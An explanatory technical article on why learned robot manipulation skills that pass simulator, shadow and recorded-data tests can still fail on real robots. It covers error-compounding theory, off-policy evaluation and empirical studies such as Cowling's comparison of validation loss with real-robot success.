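# Why learned robot skills that pass sandbox and shadow tests can fail in real deployment

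## How learned robot skills are tested before they are put to work

A learned robot skill, which researchers also call a policy, is a trained model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot motions for a task, such as picking parts out of a bin or folding a shirt. For older robots, engineers wrote separate programs for perception, planning and control, and could inspect each one. A learned skill has no such written rules, so its developers find out what it does mainly by running it. They usually run it first in a simulator, in a staged test cell, or alongside the controller that already does the job, where a failure does little harm. A skill can pass all of these tests and still perform badly once deployed.

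### How a policy learns and what it does

*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source software library, sets out two main ways to train a policy. In one, imitation learning, a person repeatedly steers the robot through the task by remote control while the software records the camera images and their commands. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar commands from similar images. Nobody has to define a score for good behaviour, and the robot does not have to explore on its own. For one popular small model, 50 demonstrations can be enough, but developers must retrain it whenever the experimental conditions change.

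The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. It attempts the task and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn higher rewards. Many projects combine the two methods. Cadene and colleagues cite work in which robots trained with demonstrations, rewards and human corrections achieved near-perfect success on difficult tasks after one to two hours of real-world training.

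A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes a written instruction as well as camera images. In the usual setup described in *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a study of computing times on small onboard computers, the model also receives readings of the robot's own state. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, which the controller carries out before calling the model again.

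A robot and its surroundings can keep moving while the model computes the next actions. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a two-armed robot that takes 50 commands a second, so one control step lasts 20 milliseconds (ms) and a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. With standard methods, their model needed 76 ms to compute a chunk, and the network added 10 to 20 ms. The inference delay, the number of control steps between taking an observation and receiving the actions computed from it, was therefore between four and five. Their proposed method needs 97 ms per chunk, which raised the delay to about six steps. During those steps, the arm must either pause or continue with the previous chunk.

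The model's computing time is only part of the lag. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, timed the other links on a physical robot:

- about 18 ms between the moment the camera captured the scene and the time stamp on the image;
- 33 ms more until the computer had the image;
- 62 ms for the model;
- 15 ms between sending a command and the arm following it.

That adds up to roughly 127 ms, not counting network transfer or queueing. A part rolling at 20 centimetres a second travels about 2.5 centimetres in that time. In those experiments, the model produced a new chunk only one to three times a second, while the arm received 30 or 50 commands a second, so the later actions in each chunk were based on even older images. The proportions differ between installations. In *X-World* (2026), the model accounted for 46 ms of a 91 ms refresh and the network for 32 ms, so a bench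 test of the model alone would have missed about half of the delay.

### A new version of a bin-picking skill

Suppose a robot arm moves parts from a bin to a tray. It currently uses version 1 of its grasping skill. The developers have trained version 2 on additional demonstrations and must decide whether to replace version 1 with it.

Learned robot skills are tested in rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task with the policy in control, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. The benchmark *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on moving items from one bin to another. It used a Franka Research 3 arm with a two-finger gripper, one camera on the wrist and another looking over the robot's shoulder. The policies had all learned the task from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, with wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. Each rollout contained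 many placements, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item.

### The stages of testing

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order of stages: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital model of the installation, shadow operation, a limited release, and full deployment once the developers have tested monitoring and rollback. Bista's main examples are communication networks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for robot skills and tests it on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. A promotion gate between stages is a rule for deciding, from the test results, whether a new version may advance and finally replace the current one.

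| Stage | Who controls the arm | Where the inputs come from | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-data score | Nobody; the arm stands idle | Stored images and commands from demonstrations | Computing time |
| Sandbox | Version 2 | A simulator, or a staged bin in a test cell | A failed run; in the cell, a dropped part and a reset |
| Shadow | Version 1, or a person | Live sensors at the working bin | Nothing at once; the bad proposal goes into a log |
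| Limited release | Version 2, with a person ready to stop it | Live sensors, on a few arms or shifts | Dropped parts, lost time, possible damage |
| Full use | Version 2, under routine monitoring | Live sensors, on every arm and shift | The same, on a larger scale and with less help at hand |

A recorded-data score is an open-loop score. The software shows version 2 a stored image, compares its proposed action with the one the demonstrator took, and moves on to the next stored image whatever version 2 proposed. The score is the average error. Wu and colleagues, for example, report tool-position errors of roughly 6 to 11 millimetres for their standard model on two recorded sequences. For the bin, such a figure would measure how closely version 2 imitates the demonstrator. The recording cannot show whether a grasp 8 millimetres off would still have held the part.

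In the sandbox the test becomes closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If version 2 pushes a part against the wall of the bin, the next image shows the part there, and version 2 has to deal with it. The sandbox in *Governed Capability Evolution* has a mode for ordinary tasks, one that adds noise, timing drift or tool failures, and one designed to provoke forbidden behaviour. It records each run's duration, retries, anomalies and recovery actions. At a physical test bin, the developers could also record the outcomes that Arkhangelskiy treats as hard failures: items lost outside the workspace, items dropped and still lying there at the end, and safety stops. A sandbox can also be a learned model. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a neural network predicts the camera and touch readings that would follow each action, and the policy acts on those predictions. The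 loop is still closed, but the physics is only as accurate as the network's predictions, so the success rates need checking against real trials.

In shadow operation, both versions receive the same live inputs from the real bin, but only version 1 moves the arm. The log would show how often version 2 chose a different part or grasp point, how long it took to respond, and whether any action it proposed would have broken a safety limit. It would not show whether version 2's grasps would have worked. Bista's sample code for this stage records both controllers' actions and the cost that a separate safety model predicts for each.

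A web company can send a small share of its traffic to new software while the old software serves the rest, but two versions of a robot skill cannot drive one gripper at the same time. *Governed Capability Evolution* therefore lists a parallel simulator as the place where a shadowed skill runs. The candidate skill then has to deal with the results of its own actions, but those results are simulated, so the test has the weaknesses of a sandbox. In a test report, "shadow" can mean this arrangement or one in which the candidate's actions are never carried out, and the two have different weaknesses.

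In a limited release, which software engineers call a canary, version 2 controls arms handling real parts outside the test cell for the first time. The monitor in *Governed Capability Evolution* tracks the recent success rate, warnings, anomalies and human interventions. When these cross a set threshold, the system can restrict the new version or roll back, which means restoring the previous version. At the bin, the supervisor would also note why each intervention happened. Rollback does not undo physical changes, so if version 2 has wedged a part under the bin's rim, the part is still stuck when version 1 takes over. Full use adds conditions that were absent from the arms and shifts chosen for the limited release, such as a different supplier's parts or low sun through a window.

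### What a good result leaves open

If version 2 succeeded in 19 of 20 sandbox picks and its shadow proposals nearly always matched version 1's actions, the developers would still lack three kinds of information, each requiring a different remedy.

Tests cover only a sample of the conditions at work. The developers chose certain parts, lights and camera positions, and the robot will meet others in use. Such a difference between training or testing and use is called a distribution shift, and people in the room may not notice it. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in none of eight rollouts from the same starting arrangements. They suspected a distribution shift but did not identify what had changed. More rollouts do not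 necessarily widen the sample. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts, so two hundred picks with four kinds of part still sample only four kinds.

A skill running in shadow never affects what happens next. Suppose version 2 would have gripped a bolt nearer its end, and the bolt would have swung round and knocked two others into a corner. Version 1 grips the bolt in the middle and the bin stays tidy, so version 2 next receives an image of a tidy bin, and the log contains one small disagreement. If version 2 had been in control, it would have faced the cluttered corner, perhaps made a larger error there, and continued from that. How far such errors grow depends partly on the task length, which is the number of control steps or stages a task needs. A longer shadow period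 would not show this growth, because version 1's actions would still determine which images version 2 receives.

Tests on real robots also usually involve few trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 83 per cent, and a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may be due to chance. More trials reduce this uncertainty, but they do not narrow the other two gaps if every trial uses the same parts under the same lamp, or if version 1 keeps control of the arm.

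### Why a success rate needs its conditions

Most reports on robot skills summarize performance as a success rate, the percentage of rollouts that succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that this figure means little without the success criteria, the starting conditions and the number of runs. They describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down on the table. Two of the three observers called the run a failure, and the third called it a success.

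Written criteria for success can differ between papers. In *F4R* (2026), a trial succeeds only if the goal condition holds at the end and the object stays stable after the robot lets go, and a scorer who does not know which method is running counts doubtful cases as failures. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a rollout succeeds if the condition holds at any moment. An arm that puts a part in the tray and then drags it out with a finger would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Automatic criteria also need checking. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. The paper excludes those five scenes and reports results out of 195.

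Starting conditions can determine which policy appears better in a test. Two shirt-folding policies tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues had similar overall success rates, 72 and 80 per cent, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy arrangements more often, it would have looked much better than the other. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, changing which side the camera and the bin stood on shifted one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two leading models.

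Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend using image overlays to match the starting scenes and alternating the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the success criteria in advance and that someone else do the scoring. They also recommend a checklist of sub-goals, because a single success rate doesn't show where a policy fails. One of their pancake-making policies flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but succeeded in only 4, because it had trouble picking the pancake up afterwards.

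The time limit and the choice of measure also affect how models rank. With a limit of 30 seconds per item, GR00T N1.6 led Arkhangelskiy's ranking at 51 per cent, ahead of π0.5 at 47 and ACT at 44. But π0.5 narrowly led on average speed relative to a human operator, and ACT led on the chance of beating the human's time on an item. The difference between GR00T and π0.5 was too small to establish on any of the measures, which the percentages alone do not show. Arkhangelskiy also surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and similar policies and found that most commonly they ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none gave confidence intervals.

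A report that version 2 of the bin-picking skill "succeeds 85 per cent of the time" gives a developer too little to judge it by. A more useful report would say that version 2 placed 17 of 20 parts in the tray within 30 seconds each and left them there, that version 1, alternating with it on the same starting layouts, placed 15, and that both used the four part types from training. With these details, a developer can weigh the result and see that 20 picks per version are only weak evidence that version 2 is better.

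## Theory: how errors grow and what logged data cannot show

Running more picks would make the comparison between version 1 and version 2 more precise, but only for the states those picks reach. Mathematical work on imitation and reinforcement learning deals with the states beyond them. It shows how far small errors can move a policy from the situations in its training data, and which facts about a policy cannot be learned from another controller's logs. Most of the results are bounds on the worst outcome possible under their assumptions, so a particular robot may do much better.

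### The classic bound

A robot's mistake changes what its camera shows next, unlike a mistake by software that labels separate photographs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task length.

Suppose an expert demonstrates a task of T steps. Each step costs between 0, for faultless work, and 1, so a rollout costs at most T. The policy's error rate ε is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert reached. The derivation then goes as follows:

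1. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the expert's actions and so meets the same states as the expert. The error rate on the expert's states therefore applies.
2. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the error probabilities at each step. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, and the T probabilities add up to Tε.
3. After the mistake, the policy may be in states that no demonstration covered, and ε gives no information about its behaviour there. At worst every remaining step costs 1, so the mistake costs at most T.
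4. Multiplying the total chance of a first mistake by its greatest cost gives an extra cost of at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

If a mistake left later states unchanged, it would cost one step at most, and the expected total would be Tε. For an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of lost steps is:

| After a mistake | T = 100 | T = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Later states are unaffected (Tε) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
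| The rest of the rollout is lost; mistakes are equally likely at every step | 4.9 | 41 |
| The rest of the rollout is lost; all mistakes happen at the first step (T²ε) | 10 | 90 |

In the last row, an extreme case, the policy has a 10 or 30 per cent chance of going wrong at the start and makes no other mistakes on the expert's states. This case shows that the bound cannot be lowered without further assumptions. All three rows have the same average error on recorded demonstrations, so a score on recorded data cannot distinguish them.

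How long a mistake's effects last matters more than the number of commands in the task. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends reading T as an effective length, the time over which one mistake can still affect later decisions. T covers one pick if the bin-picking arm returns to a fixed position after each part and the other parts lie undisturbed, but it covers several if a bad grasp buries the next bolt.

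### Corrections on the learner's own states

The damage in step 3 arises because the demonstrations don't show what to do in the states that follow a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a way to collect this missing data, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it control the system. An expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have chosen. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat the process.

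During this collection, the system records the expert's proposals without carrying them out. This reverses the roles in shadow operation and lets the developers observe the states that the candidate causes. In a racing game described by Bagnell, a policy trained only on demonstrations failed three or four times a lap, and more demonstrations did not fix the problem. DAgger reduced the failures to nearly zero with the same number of labelled examples.

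The improved guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. Suppose an expert could recover from any bad grip on a bolt within five steps, so u = 5. With ε = 0.001 and T = 300, the limit would be 1.5 lost steps instead of 90. But if the bolt can fall behind the bench, where even an expert cannot finish the task, u approaches T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

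The model must also be able to learn the expert's corrections. After enough rounds, either at least one of the policies performs well or, as Bagnell notes, the growing collection of situations has become too hard for the model to fit. The learner has to run while it still makes mistakes, so developers would normally run it in a test cell.

### When task length drops out

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a guarantee for learning from demonstrations alone that does not worsen with task length. It scores each rollout by its total reward, which lies between 0 and R. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a policy that agrees with the expert throughout a rollout earns the same reward. The policy's expected reward therefore falls short of the expert's by at most R times the chance that they disagree at any point in the rollout.

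That chance is at most Tε. If each step can earn or lose one unit, R = T, which gives the classic T²ε bound. But if performance is measured by success rate, each rollout counts as 0 or 1, so R = 1. With an error rate of 0.001, imitation could lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points over 100 steps and 30 points over 300.

Foster and colleagues remove the remaining T by treating each complete demonstration as one example and training with the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. The chance that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a new rollout is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however long each one is. This requires a model that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly (realizability) and that uses the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not need a larger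 model. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer.

Ross and Bagnell's classic bound fixes the error rate per step and lengthens the task, whereas Foster and colleagues' result fixes the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as T rises. A developer who has measured ε = 0.001 for a finished policy cannot use Foster and colleagues' result to dismiss the classic bound. Bagnell also considers realizability far too strict an assumption in general.

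### Continuous actions

In both arguments, a policy agrees with the expert only if its action matches exactly. That makes sense for choices such as "left" or "right", but a robot arm receives continuous numbers. If the policy commands 412.3 millimetres and the expert commanded 412.4, that counts as a disagreement, although the difference may not matter.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) quantifies this difficulty. From n noiseless samples, a learner can estimate a smoothly varying function on an interval to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the expected rate at which its estimate differs at all from the true value is still 1. The earlier bounds are useless when ε is 1, so a theory for continuous actions has to track the size of each error and how the physical system changes it.

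Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such errors can grow exponentially with task length, even when the system settles down after a disturbance, both when left alone and when the expert controls it. In their worst case, the learner's policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has no randomness that depends on the state. Over T steps, its error in use can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor proportional to 1.05^T. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300, although a ceiling on the total error stops the growth earlier.

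A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x be the robot's deviation from the expert's path and u the policy's correction. The next deviation is 1.05x + u in the first system and −1.05x + u in the second. The expert never deviates, so x is zero in every demonstration and the data are identical for both systems. A correction of u = −1.05x removes the deviation in one step in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.1 in the second. With no correction, the deviation grows in size by 5 per cent a step in both systems, and no correction proportional to x keeps growth below that rate in both.

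This simplified system would drift away if left alone. The full proof uses pairs of systems that would settle if the policy did nothing, but a policy that did nothing would fail to imitate the expert. The result is worse for systems that are unstable without control, where the error can double at every step for any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their harder construction and found that the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the error in rollouts rose.

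But ordinary imitation avoids exponential error growth if the expert's demonstrations spread out enough around the usual path and the expert reliably returns from disturbances. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show how to create this spread. They add small random disturbances to the expert's commands in some demonstrations but record the undisturbed command as the correct answer. The policy then trains on examples of the expert recovering.

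### Why action chunks can help

Zhang and colleagues prove that carrying out an action chunk without new observations can reduce errors, even though the policy cannot correct them before the chunk ends. They assume that the physical system shrinks deviations by itself, so that if two copies of the robot start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the distance between them decays by at least a fixed proportion over time. A long enough chunk gives deviations time to shrink before the policy reacts again. The total error then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, regardless of T.

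Robot arms often come closer to meeting this assumption when the policy commands positions and a fast conventional controller moves the gripper to them. An error in one commanded position then has little effect once the next command arrives. The guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunk, so it does not apply if the policy predicts many actions and the robot uses only the first. Zhang and colleagues write that chunking "is not a silver bullet", because an unstable system can amplify an error before the policy receives its next observation.

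*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action and measured how far the disturbed rollout moved from an undisturbed one, first while both replayed the same remaining actions and then while the policy replanned at every step. In most states, the result was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was common and clear decay was rare, and replanning seldom turned growth into decay. At the median rate for demonstrations of moving a can, a deviation becomes about 1.24 times as large after 24 steps. For the harder "square" task, it becomes about 1.5 times as large. Most growth came early, so extending these rates to hundreds of steps would exaggerate the growth.

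Stability is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that chunks work. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with delayed policies, which compute a fresh action at every step but from an image several steps old:

| Simulated tasks | One action from the current image | Action chunks | Delayed policy |
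|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, average of 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Robomimic tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so fewer chances to err cannot explain their success on Libero-90. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older image shows a state less affected by the policy's own recent mistakes. It also helps the policy copy human habits such as pausing before pulling a drawer. Chunking helped further on tool hanging, which they attribute to combining predictions made from images of different ages. All these policies were trained to act on old images, so the results do not suggest that an unexpected sensor delay would be harmless.

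*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise gives accumulated error a limited role. In its experiments, measures that reduced accumulated error changed the best chunk length only modestly. The effect of accumulated error was clearest with just 100 demonstrations, where even a policy copying an expert without memory did best when it executed four actions at a time. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof that chunks can stop errors from growing under certain conditions. The later experiments measure how much of the benefit on particular tasks comes from that effect.

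A formula from *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) helps to explain why the growth laws differ so much. It limits the robot's deviation after time t to the policy's error on the expert's path multiplied by (L/β)(e^(βt) − 1), where L and β describe how the system responds. In a one-dimensional linear system with a constant error, this is the exact deviation, and β may be positive, zero or negative. Suppose L is 1 and the error pushes the robot off course at 1 millimetre a second. After ten seconds:

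- with β = 0.5 per second, deviations feed on themselves and the robot is about 295 millimetres off;
- as β approaches zero, errors simply add up to 10 millimetres;
- with β = −0.5, the system keeps pulling the robot back, and the deviation levels off near 2 millimetres.

The policy's error on the recorded path is the same in all three cases. To tell which case applies, a developer has to know how the arm, the objects and the policy behave together after a disturbance.

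### Two bins with the same shadow log

Shadow operation has a further limitation that would remain even if the task lasted only one step. Suppose version 1 always grips bolts in the middle, while version 2 always proposes gripping them near the end. Consider two bins:

| | Bin A: dry bolts | Bin B: bolts with oily ends |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a middle grip | 90% | 90% |
| Success with an end grip | 95% | 10% |

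The oil does not show in the camera images, and the two bins look alike. Both versions therefore receive the same images in either bin. Version 1 takes the same actions and succeeds equally often in both, and version 2 makes the same proposals. Every possible shadow log has the same probability in bin A as in bin B, so any calculation based on the log must give the same answer for both.

Version 2's real success rate is 95 per cent in one bin and 10 per cent in the other. An estimate of 52.5 per cent, halfway between them, would be wrong by 42.5 points in either bin, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. More shadow picks would not help, because the log would still lack the result of an action that nobody carried out. Statisticians say that such a log does not identify the success rate.

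If the two versions sometimes agree, the log gives partial information about version 2. Suppose they choose the same grasp in 80 per cent of scenes and version 1 succeeds in 90 per cent of those. These scenes contribute 72 points to version 2's success rate on a single pick. The other 20 per cent could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the rate lies between 72 and 92 per cent. Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops such ranges on the assumption that similar actions in similar situations have similar outcomes. For the bolts, this would mean that moving the grip by a millimetre can change the chance of success by only a limited amount, which would not hold at the sharp edge of an oil patch.

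Even when versions 1 and 2 agree on most picks, the log shows little about how version 2 would perform over a long sequence. If they have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each pick, independent of the other picks, they agree on all of 20 consecutive picks only about 1 per cent of the time. After the first disagreement, the log records the bin as version 1's picks left it, which is no longer the bin version 2 would have faced.

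### When logged data can be enough

Estimating how one policy would perform from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. It has standard conditions, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out. In terms of the bin, they are:

- the recorded result of an action is the result that the same action would have had if version 2 had chosen it;
- version 1 sometimes takes every action that version 2 might take in the same situation, a condition known as overlap or positivity;
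- the log includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result.

Shadow operation with a deterministic version 1 usually fails the second condition. When a person controls the arm, the third condition may fail too. An operator might notice the oil by its smell or by the way a bolt slides, and avoid the end grip for a reason the cameras did not record.

If all the conditions hold, importance weighting can correct for the difference between the two policies. Write μ(a|s) for the probability that the active policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the candidate's probability. Each logged rollout i receives the weight

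wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)].

The estimated success rate is the average of weight times result across all rollouts, where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The more often the candidate would take an action, the more that action counts.

Suppose that, in a one-step task, version 1 randomly chooses a middle grip 90 per cent of the time and an end grip 10 per cent of the time. Version 2 would use them 20 and 80 per cent of the time. In 1,000 logged picks by version 1, 810 of 900 middle grips and 60 of 100 end grips succeed. Each middle grip has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222, and each end grip has a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. Version 2's estimated success rate is therefore (810 × 0.222 + 60 × 8)/1,000, or about 66 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for version 1 in the same log.

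That estimate depends mostly on the 100 end grips, and the problem gets worse as the task gets longer. Five end grips in a row have a weight of 8⁵, or 32,768, but version 1 produces such a sequence only about once in 100,000 attempts. An ordinary log would probably contain none, and if it did contain one, that one would dominate the average. If version 1 never uses an end grip, μ is zero and the formula gives no usable value. The same problem occurs when two policies each output one exact position and those positions differ even slightly.

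*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends off-policy evaluation as a promotion gate, and describes ways to steady the estimates by combining the weights with a model of the outcomes. The data need to cover only the candidate's own path through the task, but ordinary shadow operation doesn't explore that path. To cover it, the robot has to try some of version 2's actions, for example in a small random share of supervised picks. The test then carries some of the physical risk of a limited release.

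### How simulator errors add up

A simulator supplies the missing path by letting version 2 carry out its own actions, but its dynamics may be slightly wrong. The simulation lemma limits how far those errors can distort a predicted result, but a small error in each predicted step can still become a large error in the predicted success of a whole task. Kearns and Singh first proved the lemma in 2002, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

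Suppose the same policy runs for T steps in the simulator and in the real bin, from the same start. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probability for any event at the next step. We can then pair simulated and real rollouts so that a pair that has matched so far separates at the next step with probability at most δ. The chance that a pair separates within T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, and the two success rates differ by at most this amount.

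| Error per step (δ) | Largest error in success rate, T = 100 | Largest error in success rate, T = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5 points | 26 points |
| 0.01 | 63 points | 95 points |

When a policy earns rewards at every step, the error bound in the survey's version of the lemma grows with the square of the effective task length. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual proofs overstate how much probability errors accumulate, and derives a tighter bound. A simulator may make a bad skill look good or a good one look bad.

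A low average prediction error does not guarantee a small δ. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces some poor simulator results to this mismatch. For example, if a bolt might either stay in the gripper or fall, a neural network could reduce its average image error by predicting a faint bolt in both places. The policy would then have to act on an image that never occurs in reality.

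The survey also gives a version of the lemma that measures the simulator's error on one policy's data and adds a term for how much the tested policy differs from that policy. A simulator tuned on version 1's logs may reproduce middle grips accurately and still get end grips wrong. Data from version 1 cannot show whether the simulator should represent bin A or bin B. To find out, the developers need at least some real end grips or a measurement of friction at the bolt's ends.

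### Multiplying success rates by stage

Many tasks consist of stages, such as finding a part, gripping it, lifting it and placing it. If each stage succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the stages are independent, the chance of completing n stages is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77 per cent for five stages and 36 per cent for 20. To complete 20 stages 95 per cent of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent.

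Stages are independent if the chance of success at one does not depend on the outcomes of the others. Conditions that stages share, such as lighting, break this independence. Suppose each stage always succeeds in good light and has a 90 per cent chance of success in bad light, with half of the rollouts in each. The average is still 95 per cent per stage, but the chance of completing 20 stages is 56 per cent, because the failures are concentrated in the badly lit rollouts.

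Other dependencies make the simple product too optimistic. Developers often test each stage from a tidy starting position, but in the full task each stage starts wherever the previous one ended. A grip can count as successful and still leave the bolt tilted for the next stage. If the first stage succeeds 95 per cent of the time but awkward starting positions reduce the success rate of each of the other 19 stages to 90 per cent, the chance of completing the task drops to 13 per cent.

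One independent second attempt at each failed stage would raise the stage success rate from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of completing all 20 stages to 95 per cent. But a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. If the policy missed the bolt because of a reflection, the reflection is probably still there. Trials that run the whole sequence and record the state in which each stage began can reveal these dependencies.

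## Studies that compare recorded-data scores with success on the robot

Recorded-data scores and shadow tests both evaluate a candidate in situations that someone else's actions produced, so the results of its own proposals stay unknown, as with the two bins of bolts. To find out how misleading the scores are in practice, several research groups have scored policies on recordings, then let the same policies control a robot and counted the successes.

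The robot studies used recordings, so their results apply to shadow tests only where the two methods are alike. Shadow inputs come live from the cameras, computer and parts in use that day, while held-out recordings often date from the same sessions as the training data. A shadow period also includes version 1's own mistakes, and it compares version 2 with version 1, even though version 1 may be the worse of the two.

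Most of the studies measure rank agreement, which is how closely two tests agree on the order of the same policies, regardless of their absolute success rates. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number between −1 and +1. Policies with lower error should succeed more often, so an error score that ranked them perfectly would have a correlation of −1 with success, and a useless one would be near 0.

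### Action error and the number of demonstrations

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested four policy families on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. ACT predicts an action chunk directly, while Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs pretrained on other data. Cowling trained each on 12 to 200 demonstrations and held out 25 more for scoring. Cowling also trained a second set of Diffusion Policy models after trimming the idle time before the demonstrator's first movement.

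Cowling scored each model by showing it the recorded images and comparing its predicted joint positions with the demonstrator's, over the steps the robot would carry out before computing a new chunk. The average difference is the action error. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints (saved models) this way and compared the scores with 930 real rollouts. Each rollout began with the arm at rest, used one of ten ball positions and had a 30-second limit.

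Checkpoints with lower action error tended to succeed more often. But extra demonstrations improve both measures, so the error might only have reflected how much data a model was trained on. Cowling therefore simulated the correlation that would arise if every checkpoint had the average success rate for its number of demonstrations.

| Model | Correlation of action error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among models with equal numbers of demonstrations |
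|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations, which a developer knows before training begins. None of the correlations in the last column differs reliably from zero. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and small differences between them would not have been detectable. Some differences were large, however, among four SmolVLA models that learned from the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their random seeds. Their action errors differed by about 1 per cent, but the arm left its rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

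At 200 demonstrations, models with lower action errors tended to do worse on the robot, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, because errors grow as predictions reach further ahead, and Cowling scored Diffusion Policy over 24 steps and ACT over 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, since both predictions cover 50 steps. Their errors at 200 demonstrations were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 per cent.

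Many developers instead track the validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out recordings. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this loss rose two- to five-fold during training while the action error stayed level or fell, by up to 29 per cent. These models learn to remove noise that the training software adds to demonstrations. The loss measures how well they do so at every noise level, but the robot receives only the finished action. Stopping training at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

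### Rollouts that never started

The most common failure in Cowling's study was an arm that never left its rest position. This happened in 96 per cent of rollouts with untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47 per cent with SmolVLA, but in none with ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. At most, they show the arm idle for a second or so before its first movement. The correct prediction for those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never moves scores well on them.

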